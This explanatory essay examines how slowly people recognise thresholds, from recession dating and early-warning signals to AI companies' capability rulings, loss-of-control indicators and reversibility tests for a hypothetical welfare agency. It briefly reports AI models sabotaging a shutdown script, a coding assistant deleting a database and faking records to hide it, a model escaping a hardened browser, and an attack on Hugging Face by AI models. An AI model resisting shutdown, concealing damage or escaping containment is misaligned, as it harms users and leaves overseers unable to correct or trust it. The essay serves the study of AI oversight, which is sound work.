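The delay in recognising a recession has been measured in the United States. A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when each recession began and ended, and announces the dates later. These are its announcements since 1980, with delays rounded to whole months.

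| Recession began | Announced | Lag | Recession ended | Announced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 months | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 months |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 months | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 months |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 months | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 months |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 months | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 months |
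| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 months | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 months |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 months |

On average, the committee has announced the start of a recession about seven months after it happened, and the end about fifteen months after. Two of the six recessions were already over when the committee announced that they had begun. In 2008 the announcement came more than two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

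The committee waits because it would rather be late than have to withdraw a date. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. In the summer of 2024 the rule signalled a recession but the economy kept growing, which is the kind of error the committee avoids by waiting.

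These economists have decades of monthly statistics and a fairly settled idea of what a recession is. People trying to date a loss of control over AI have neither, so they will probably take longer to recognise it unless the change is very large.

### Can a system give early warning?

A recognition lag would matter less if observers could see a tipping point coming. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) explains why this might be possible. Many systems recover from small shocks more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point. The effects of successive shocks then pile up, so the system varies more widely and each measurement is more like the one before it.

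In the agency model, recovery slows as the outside push nears the threshold. With no push, a small disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 0.5 units of the model's time. This takes 1.2 units at a push of −0.3 and 5.3 units at −0.38, just short of the threshold. If small random shocks keep arriving, the variance of the agency's ability is 2.3 times its original level at −0.3 and more than ten times at −0.38. The warning signs therefore appear before the threshold, but mostly close to it. At −0.3 the agency is already more than three-quarters of the way there, and an observer with a short record could easily attribute the extra variation to chance.

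The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected that many studies tested such signals by taking historical records of systems that had collapsed and looking for warning signs in the years before. Boettiger (2012), in *Talking points*, compares this to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court hears that the evidence would be unlikely if the defendant were innocent and concludes that the defendant is probably guilty. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 agencies are approaching a tipping point, and a warning signal appears in 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. The signal therefore appears in 16 agencies that are in danger and 98 that are not, so an agency with the signal has only a 14 per cent chance of being in danger. Someone who studied only collapsed agencies would find the signal in 80 per cent of them and miss the 98 false alarms.

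Selecting systems because they collapsed also distorts the warning signal. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that switched state purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point, and found that the usual statistics gave too many false warnings in these systems' records. A system that is about to switch by chance must first drift far from its resting point, and this drift can look like slow recovery. In early 2013, they wrote in *From patterns to predictions* that nobody had yet used the theory to predict a natural catastrophe, and that warning signals that work for every kind of system probably don't exist.

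Experiments can avoid the selection problem. In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings*, Pace and colleagues (2017) slowly added nutrients to a lake, which eventually causes a bloom of algae-like bacteria. They decided in advance how large the warning signals had to be before they would stop. When the signals passed those limits, the researchers stopped adding nutrients, and the lake soon resembled a nearby one that had received none. A third lake, where they kept adding nutrients, had a large bloom. This is good evidence that early warnings can come in time to prevent harm, but the researchers already knew what would cause a bloom, had other lakes for comparison, and could stop adding the nutrients themselves.

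Few institutions meet those conditions, and some thresholds give no such signal. For example, the agency cannot tell from slower recovery that a contractor is about to wipe its records.

### Observers who change

Once people know how something turned out, they find it hard to remember how uncertain it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. People who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. A Gurkha victory got about 21 per cent from people who weren't told the outcome and 38 per cent from those told that the Gurkhas had won. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still gave the reported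 outcome a higher probability.

Hindsight bias may delay recognition indirectly. It makes past thresholds seem more obvious than they were, so people may expect to notice the next one too. After a failure, it can also lead investigators to blame officials for missing signs that looked like noise at the time. Capoccia and Kelemen cite a similar criticism of historians who explain events by large structural causes and forget that the people involved could have chosen differently. Writing forecasts down partly corrects for hindsight bias, because people can later check what probability they gave at the time.

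People's sense of what is normal also changes. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural level, so nobody noticed the full decline.

The process can take much less than a generation. *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted a lot about the weather when temperatures were unusual for their area and the time of year, but less if the same unusual temperatures had occurred in recent years. The best estimate was that people judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Extreme temperatures still made the mood of posts worse after people had stopped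 remarking on them, which suggests that people had stopped noticing the change but had not adapted to it. Twitter users aren't a random sample of the public, and posting about the weather is only a rough measure of noticing it.

No one has shown that people adjust to AI at the same speed, but if they do, they could overlook most of a long decline. Suppose the caseworkers' unaided score falls by 3 points a year. Someone who always compares the current score with the one from five years earlier will see a 15-point loss in year five, year ten and year fifteen, although the total loss by year fifteen is 45 points. A cumulative-sum test has the same problem if the agency keeps updating the "normal" score from recent results.

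### What better measurement can remove

Better measurement helps most with noise. If the monthly variation comes mainly from the small number of claims tested, testing four times as many would halve the standard deviation. The agency would then detect a 2-point drop in about 6 months instead of 16, with the same rate of false alarms. More accurate estimates would also shrink the auditor's margin for error.

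Data can't settle how many caseworkers count as "enough" or show what a future government will attempt. The agency has to deal with vagueness by choosing a line, and with dependence on later events by making claims about named people, a budget and a date. Measurement can help with hindsight and shifting baselines, because a fixed baseline and a written forecast protect against both. But the agency must leave the baseline unchanged, and someone with the authority to act must keep comparing new results with it. The agency also has to test its caseworkers before it introduces the AI system, because nobody can measure their original ability after they have relied on it for five years.

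## What happened when AI thresholds were written down in advance?

AI companies have been writing down capability thresholds since 2023 so that they don't have to argue about what level of capability is dangerous when a model is already finished and competitors are close behind. Models began reaching these thresholds in May 2025.

| Ruling | What the line says, in short | Company's finding | What followed |
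|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction | Not determined | Filters on weapons questions, over 100 security controls |
| OpenAI, July 2025: ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | No definitive evidence | Refusals, expert review of flagged requests |
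| OpenAI, February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks | Cannot rule out | Monitoring, restricted access to advanced features |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026: Astra, Critical in cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and executes novel attacks | Cannot rule out | Pause in work that fell short of new security rules |
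| OpenAI, 1 September 2026: Astra, Critical in cyber | The same | Threshold met | Release two days later, with advanced cyber access limited |

In every case the company itself set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether the threshold had been crossed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

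### Treated as crossed

Anthropic applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy to Claude Opus 4 while saying that it didn't know whether the model needed them. The policy required the safeguards for any model that reached the threshold or that the company couldn't show to be sufficiently far below it. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for people who had only the internet. That was too much help for Anthropic to dismiss, but it didn't prove that a novice could build a weapon. The safeguards were ready because, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started work on them when its newest model didn't yet require them.

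OpenAI reported mixed evidence in biology. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert on a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols. On ten very hard questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts each spent a few hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but that inexperienced people would still need practical laboratory skills and that its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

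OpenAI relied on the trend as well as the test scores. It argued that each recent gain looked minor on its own, but that such steps could together carry a model across the line. This is the sorites paradox again, and OpenAI dealt with it the only way it could, by choosing a model to treat as over the line. In a public post that Fortune (2025) quoted, an OpenAI researcher wrote that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence.

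The cyber ruling used a more explicit procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyberattacks with severe consequences all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and calls the pass marks "canary thresholds". A model that fails any test is not High, but one that passes all three may not be High either, because the tests leave out factors such as defenders who notice the attack and respond.

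GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor had fallen short on consistency, but on the test that OpenAI links to consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent and its predecessor 87. The test has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. If the pass mark lay between those scores, luck could easily have decided which model crossed it first. OpenAI had predicted in November 2025 that its models would soon reach High.

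Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then announced that the model "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported, although the company said it lacked definitive evidence. The dispute that followed shows that people can disagree about what a company promised to do even after it agrees to treat a threshold as crossed. The *Preparedness Framework* lists safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a condition for large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cyber. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The framework mentions that autonomy requirement in its description of the risk but not in its list of safeguards for cyber, and OpenAI conceded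 that the wording was "ambiguous".

### What "cannot rule out" changes

A company can promise to apply safeguards once a model is shown to be above a threshold, or to apply them until the model is shown to be below it. The choice determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the company's estimates can be wrong by 5 in either direction. Under the first promise, the company acts when its estimate reaches 65, and under the second, when it reaches 55. If the model's ability rises by one unit a month, safeguards start ten months earlier under the second promise. When the estimate is between 55 and 65, the company can't tell which side of the threshold the model is on, and better tests would narrow that range.

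The second promise also gives companies a reason to improve their tests, because a larger error makes them act sooner. If a company's tests have an error of 10, the first promise lets it wait until 70, while the second makes it act at 50.

The second promise, though, makes it harder to record when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI used almost the same wording about biology for GPT-5 in August 2025, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Once every new model gets the safeguards anyway, a company has little reason to find out which one first needed them. OpenAI's models may have crossed the biology threshold in 2025, or later, or not yet. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online critique, raised a similar question about Claude Opus 4, asking how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from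 one that Anthropic treats as if it had.

"Cannot rule out" also does not specify a probability. A company could honestly say it whether the chance was 3 per cent or 60 per cent. This matters much more when the company has promised to stop than when the safeguard is a filter on questions about pathogens, which inconveniences few people.

### Astra and the promise to halt

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high". OpenAI had a model above that threshold less than seventeen months after publishing the framework.

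According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company made its first ruling after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical, and it told the public the next day. It also paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Astra results and the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was only then rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. The large run restarted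 on 28 August, four days before OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release on 3 September.

Whether this counts as a halt depends on how one reads the promise. OpenAI did stop a good deal of work, and it says the new security rules brought "great cost and delays". The monitoring alone adds roughly a fifth to the computing bill for the work it covers. But some Astra training met the new rules and continued. OpenAI could also fulfill the promise by itself, since it required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards that it judged good enough. A critic had similarly complained in *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the 2025 biology ruling, that OpenAI's standard for High security was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

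The evidence for the final ruling was much stronger than in the earlier cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took over the computer running it, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system. Astra also found two unknown flaws during a test that was supposed to use known ones. It is still debatable whether a browser and an operating system amount to the "many" critical systems in the threshold, but OpenAI resolved this ordinary vagueness on the cautious side.

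OpenAI did fairly well at recognizing that the threshold had been crossed. It took 25 days to go from doubt to a firm ruling, whereas American economists take about seven months to announce a recession. Astra became Critical on an unknown day during its training, so the full lag was longer, but it was probably not years.

The threshold was less useful as a warning of lost control. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI models other than Astra, none of which the company had designated Critical. The Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, but the attack also depended on what the models would do when a task was hard and on whether anyone was watching. In July, experts quoted by Fortune (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models used inside the company, the same safeguards the Midas Project had asked about in February.

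### Asking the staff

Thresholds for automated AI research matter most to anyone who expects recursive self-improvement, and they are the hardest to test. For a long time, Anthropic's policy set this threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

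Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if 17 per cent of all staff had thought the model could do it, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, one of 18 people thought Anthropic already had such a replacement, and four thought the model had an even chance of becoming one with three months' work on its tools. The company suspected that those numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. It may well be right, because people often misread survey questions, but following up only with those who say yes can only lower the count.

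Anthropic also has a threshold for the pace of progress. An earlier version of its policy measured this pace by effective computation, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective computation for leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it helped compress two years of such growth into one, a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration.

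That finding is compatible with Anthropic's claim that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research by August. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest one step after another at their old speed, the research would go 1/0.74 times as fast, or about 1.35 times. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude probably speeds up some of the remaining work too. But without that extra help, Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, so a company could hand over much of its research before reaching the threshold.

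The word "sustained" builds in a delay. It protects against mistaking one good month for a trend, but if a company waits six months to be sure that progress has doubled, it will have made a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace by then. The problem is greater with one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement. That test is met when a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and this pace is sustained "for several months". If "several" means four, the company will have gone through about four generations before it can say that the threshold has been crossed. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would come sooner but is much harder to define.

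### When the company moves the line

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if a model needed safeguards that the company didn't have. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment. Anthropic now says it would hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old rule, it publishes plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

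Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds were less clear than it had hoped, because models passed the quick tests while slower, better studies were inconclusive about how dangerous the models were, which left what the company described as a zone of ambiguity. Governments had not stepped in as it had expected. Some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as security that could keep out a determined foreign state, were probably beyond any single company. And if a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

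Critics answered that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, thought the change showed that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a definite threshold, danger could rise slowly without any single moment prompting people to act. Anthropic had loosened a promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model, but it later dropped the commitment.

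The argument about rivals is serious, and OpenAI's framework has had a milder exception for them since 2025. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. But it must first confirm this rigorously, judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's exception is wider because it applies whenever competitors are close. The leading companies are only months apart, so competitors are usually close and the condition for a pause will rarely hold.

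Changing a badly drawn threshold can be an improvement, but outsiders can't easily distinguish that from a retreat from the commitment, particularly when a company makes the change just as its models approach the threshold. Reporting each new model against both the old and new thresholds would help, for much the same reason that the welfare agency should keep its original baseline.

### A line that anyone can calculate

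The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer can work this out before training begins. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to stop.

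The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. At the rates of algorithmic progress in Barnett's paper, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations this year could be matched next year with about 3 × 10²⁴ at the slow rate, or under 2 × 10²³ at the fast one. A developer could then reproduce the model's abilities while staying below the threshold. Some models also give better answers when they compute for longer during use, which doesn't count as training. A wasteful developer, meanwhile, could cross the threshold with a mediocre model.

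The Act allows for some of this by letting a developer argue that its model is harmless, and by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. The threshold makes sense as an easy way to choose which models to examine closely. But crossing it is very weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and staying below it will become weaker evidence each year that a model is safe.

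### Measuring loss of control more directly

Neither computing power nor hacking ability shows whether people could still change course. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to get closer to that question. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming threat in advance and then look for them. They propose seven signs:

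- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is the wrong one elsewhere
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

They found examples of all seven, many from experiments. In 79 of 100 runs in the first trials by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script that would have shut it down. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in some models but didn't eliminate it.

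The paper also has a scale of warning levels from 0, for no signs anywhere, to 5, for an emergency in which controls have failed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't formally say which level applies now. One of their own examples could fit two levels, which suggests why choosing one would be difficult. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, made up more than 4,000 user records to hide it, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. An isolated incident in real use belongs at level 2. But they find three of the seven signs in this case, along with concealment and measurable harm, and those are criteria for level 4.

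The attack on Hugging Face would be just as hard to classify. It began in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but ended inside another company's systems. Somebody would have to decide which criteria take priority before anyone could use the scale to tell whether the risk was rising. The institute has promised to keep monitoring, but a list of incidents doesn't yet measure the risk, because more incidents may mean only that more people are looking for them.

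These signs concern the behaviour of AI systems, so they would miss gradual disempowerment. To detect it, Kulveit and colleagues proposed measures of human influence. In the economy, they suggest tracking the share of output that goes to AI, separately from labour and capital, and how many important decisions companies leave to AI systems. In culture, they would track how much of the most widely read and watched material comes mainly from AI, and how much people depend on AI for company and emotional support. In politics, they would look at whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand unaided, how much AI contributes to policy and court decisions, and whether democratic pressure still changes outcomes.

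Nobody seems to have collected these measures as a set, and the existing data only partly matches them. Statistical offices publish workers' share of income, but they count income from AI as part of the return to capital or company profits. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles in a large sample of the web, but also that such articles rarely appeared in search results. Kulveit and colleagues asked about widely consumed culture, for which the figure may be much lower. The political measures are even harder to produce, because somebody would have to estimate what a government would have done without public pressure. None of the measures has a defined threshold, so even a complete set would show the direction of change but not whether a threshold had been crossed.

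### The call for international red lines

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used to do, and to enforce the agreement robustly. The call gave examples, such as handing over control of nuclear weapons or letting AI systems copy themselves without permission, but left the exact lines to governments.

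By early December 2026, no such agreement appeared to exist, and one looked very unlikely before the deadline. The closest were the US–China dialogue and the White House accord, neither of which sets binding limits. Some red lines would be easier to apply than capability thresholds. For example, a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons concerns what governments do, and they know whether they have done it. A ban on models that could copy themselves and escape would raise the same problem OpenAI had with Astra. Governments would have to agree on who gets to test a model, and on whether it counts as crossing the line when nobody can rule out that it has the ability.

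## How can we test whether an arrangement is still reversible?

A reversibility test is a procedure for finding out whether people could still undo an arrangement, who could do it, how fast and at what cost. It can give a welfare agency some evidence of whether it could still manage without its AI system. Capability thresholds and red lines don't provide that evidence, because they concern what an AI system can do or what governments may do with it.

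### Four questions

The word "reversible" tells us very little unless we define it. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. A family that waited eight months for housing benefit will never get those months back. By a looser definition, nearly everything is reversible, since a rich enough government could rebuild almost any agency in fifty years.

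Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or also evaluates it. People discussing AI can misunderstand each other if they use the word in different senses. An engineer may call the loss of an agency's records irreversible because nothing can physically restore them. An economist may call a contract irreversible because it costs more to break than to keep, even though the agency could break it tomorrow.

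Researchers often use "reversible" and "irreversible" without defining them. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 papers that made substantial use of these terms, and nearly 75 per cent gave no definition. Some used "irreversible" for a final loss, such as an extinction, and others for a change that people couldn't undo on a timescale that matters to them.

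Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore what a system does. Besides the cost of revoking an action and the chance of finding a substitute, he considers how long the effects last. That leaves out the actor. A flooded road that the national government could repair in a month may be gone for good if the village has to pay for it. Adding the actor gives a test with four questions:

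- Back to what state?
- By whose action?
- Within what time?
- At what cost?

People tend to skip the question of which state they want to be able to return to. For an agency that uses AI to decide claims, "going back" could mean restoring the old caseworkers and procedure, having people decide the claims in some other way, or having the claims decided correctly by any means, perhaps with another company's AI. An agency that replaces one AI supplier with another has shown that it can leave a supplier, but not that it can work without AI.

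### What makes an arrangement easy to correct

Collingridge wanted people to think about correction before they choose a technology. By the definition Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and they can end it quickly and cheaply. Discovering a mistake therefore matters as much as being able to reverse it. An agency's arrangement is not easy to correct if the agency could return to caseworkers in a month but would need three years to notice that it was refusing the wrong people.

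Genus and Stirling describe several of Collingridge's other criteria. He advised keeping a range of technical options available, so that society doesn't come to rely on one. He preferred technologies that are insensitive to error, where a wrong choice makes little difference to the result, and those with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. If nobody knows that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because people lose less money when they abandon them. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, among other cases.

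An AI system can look flexible by most of these signs. The agency may rent it by the month and install it in a few weeks. But rebuilding the workforce that the agency lets go is slow and expensive, because good caseworkers take a long time to train. The agency therefore learns more if it applies Collingridge's signs to whatever the AI system replaces, as well as to the system itself.

Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners build extra supply in case demand grows, consumers get used to plentiful energy and use more of it, and the growth then seems to justify the planners' forecast. Something similar could happen if the agency bought enough AI capacity for twice as many claims, and then doubled the length of the application form because the system reads long forms at no extra cost. Caseworkers would then need longer for each claim, so returning to caseworkers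 would be harder even if none had resigned.

Croy objects that correctability costs money and that nobody can estimate how much early on. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. He adds that we can be sure mistakes will happen without knowing that they will be bad enough to justify the expense. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be at least as reasonable. He would settle for including some correctable options among those that people are developing.

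This is a strong objection to choosing a technology by its correctability before anyone has used it. It is much weaker a year after the agency has installed its system, when managers can count the remaining caseworkers and time them at work. Croy does seem to be right, though, to fault Collingridge for thinking people could judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it would interact with its surroundings. The flexibility of the agency's system depends on the number of claims, the supply of recruits and the law.

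### An agency that loses its way back

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to decide 10,000 claims a month (all figures here are invented). A caseworker without AI can decide 50 a month, so the agency would need 200 caseworkers to do all the work without AI. It can hire 20 a month. A backlog of more than 20,000 claims would break the law.

Suppose the agency withdraws the AI system when it has 100 caseworkers left. In the first month they decide 5,000 claims and another 5,000 go into the backlog. Twenty recruits start work each month after that, so the backlog grows by 4,000 in the second month, and then by 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000. In the sixth month the agency has 200 caseworkers and the backlog stops growing, at 15,000. If the agency keeps hiring at that rate, it clears the backlog by the end of the eleventh month.

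With only 80 caseworkers left, the backlog grows by 6,000 in the first month and peaks at 21,000, which is illegal. The agency needs at least 84 caseworkers to keep the peak legal, since it would be 19,800 with 84 and 20,100 with 83. Once an ordinary resignation takes the number from 84 to 83, the agency can no longer lawfully withdraw the system at once. The change isn't visible that day, because the AI system still decides claims on time and the head of the agency still has the same legal power to switch it off.

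Earlier, "enough caseworkers" was too vague to define a threshold. Here the law sets a limit on the backlog, and the four questions make the conditions specific: people must decide every claim, the agency must manage with its present hiring powers, it must switch the system off immediately, and the backlog must not exceed 20,000. A different answer to any of these questions changes the threshold. If an agency with 80 caseworkers may keep the system for one more month while it hires, it will have 100 when it switches off, and the backlog will peak at 15,000. But a system that the agency no longer trusts will have made another 10,000 decisions. Parliament could also raise the legal limit. So 83 caseworkers are too few for this agency to withdraw the system immediately under this law, but that doesn't yet make the arrangement irreversible for everyone who could attempt the correction.

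The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that recruits work at full speed from their first day and that the remaining caseworkers are as fast as they were before the AI system arrived. The table gives the peak backlog if one of these assumptions is wrong.

| Caseworkers left | Original assumptions | Recruits train for three months first | Everyone decides 40 claims a month |
|---|---|---|---|
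| 140 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 14,400 |
| 120 | 10,000 | 22,000 | 19,600 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 25,600 |
| 80 | 21,000 | 39,000 | 32,400 |

An agency with 100 caseworkers passes the test under the original assumptions but fails badly under either alternative. If recruits need three months' training, the agency needs at least 126 caseworkers to pass, up from 84.

### Reviews, drills, withdrawals and expiry clauses

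A paper review is a calculation like this one. It costs little, harms nobody, and would detect the problem at an agency with 60 caseworkers. But the reviewers need a source for the figure of 50 claims a month, and if they use an old manual, their error may be larger than the margin.

The result also depends on who does the review. Collingridge worried about fields that a few experts dominate. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. In the agency's case, the AI supplier may soon know more than anyone else about how claims get decided. The supplier could then give the review useful evidence, but it would be poorly placed to judge whether the agency could do without its system.

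In a drill, people do the work without AI for a limited time or in one office, while the AI system can be switched back on if needed. This would show whether caseworkers still manage 50 claims a month or only 40. It might also reveal problems that no one had written down, such as a database that only the AI system can search.

A short drill can be too easy, though. About 2,500 claims arrive in a week, so even an agency with no caseworkers would end a one-week drill with a backlog far below the legal limit. The agency has to measure how quickly and accurately people work during the drill and put those figures into the calculation.

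A drill also has to test the right tasks. Park and colleagues cite research by Casner and Schooler on airline pilots who had relied on autopilots for years. The pilots had kept most of their physical flying skills, but 38 per cent failed basic tests of situational awareness, or keeping track of what is going on around the aircraft. A drill limited to handling the controls would have missed this problem. A small decline in skill can push many people just below a pass mark, so the failure rate doesn't support Park and colleagues' reading of it as a fall of about 38 per cent in average skill.

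Regular drills may even preserve the ability they measure. In Park and colleagues' simulations, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much skill. Nobody has yet observed an effect of that size in a real workforce.

An actual withdrawal gives stronger evidence because no one can rely on the system coming back next week, so the agency has to find and pay the recruits. Ecologists sometimes test reversibility this way. Buhr and colleagues mention research that used attempts to turn juniper woodland back into grassland to distinguish irreversible changes from those that only showed hysteresis. But if a welfare agency's attempt fails, applicants go without their money, so it makes sense to start with a review and a drill.

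An expiry clause ends permission to use a system on a set date unless someone renews it. It doesn't measure whether the arrangement is still reversible, but it makes removal the default, so the system's supporters have to win a vote, whereas normally its critics would. Reformers who want to keep a way back would need the clause to end the permission rather than the restriction. A 2019 California law did the opposite. It banned face recognition in police body cameras but expired at the start of 2023, which made the technology legal again.

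Legislators can also keep renewing a permission that was meant to expire. The US Congress attached expiry dates to some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then extended them repeatedly before some lapsed in March 2020. If permission for the AI system ran out when the agency had 80 caseworkers, parliament would have to choose between renewal and an illegal backlog, and it would probably renew. The agency would need six months to hire the missing 120 people, so the drill should take place well over six months before the expiry date.

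### What happened when people lost their AI help

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues tested what happens when students lose AI help. Their randomised experiment involved nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers, and a control group had no AI. All of them then took exams without AI.

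During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exams, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same as the control group. A school that looked only at practice scores would have misjudged what its students could do alone.

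Park and colleagues use the 17 per cent figure to estimate how fast people forget, and claim that students who delegated completely showed "persistent deficits". The experiment doesn't support either very well. It shows that one group learned less new material than another, not that anyone lost a skill they already had, and the researchers didn't follow the students to see whether they caught up. For the welfare agency, the result is most relevant to recruits who learn the job using AI, since they may never have been able to decide 50 claims a month alone.

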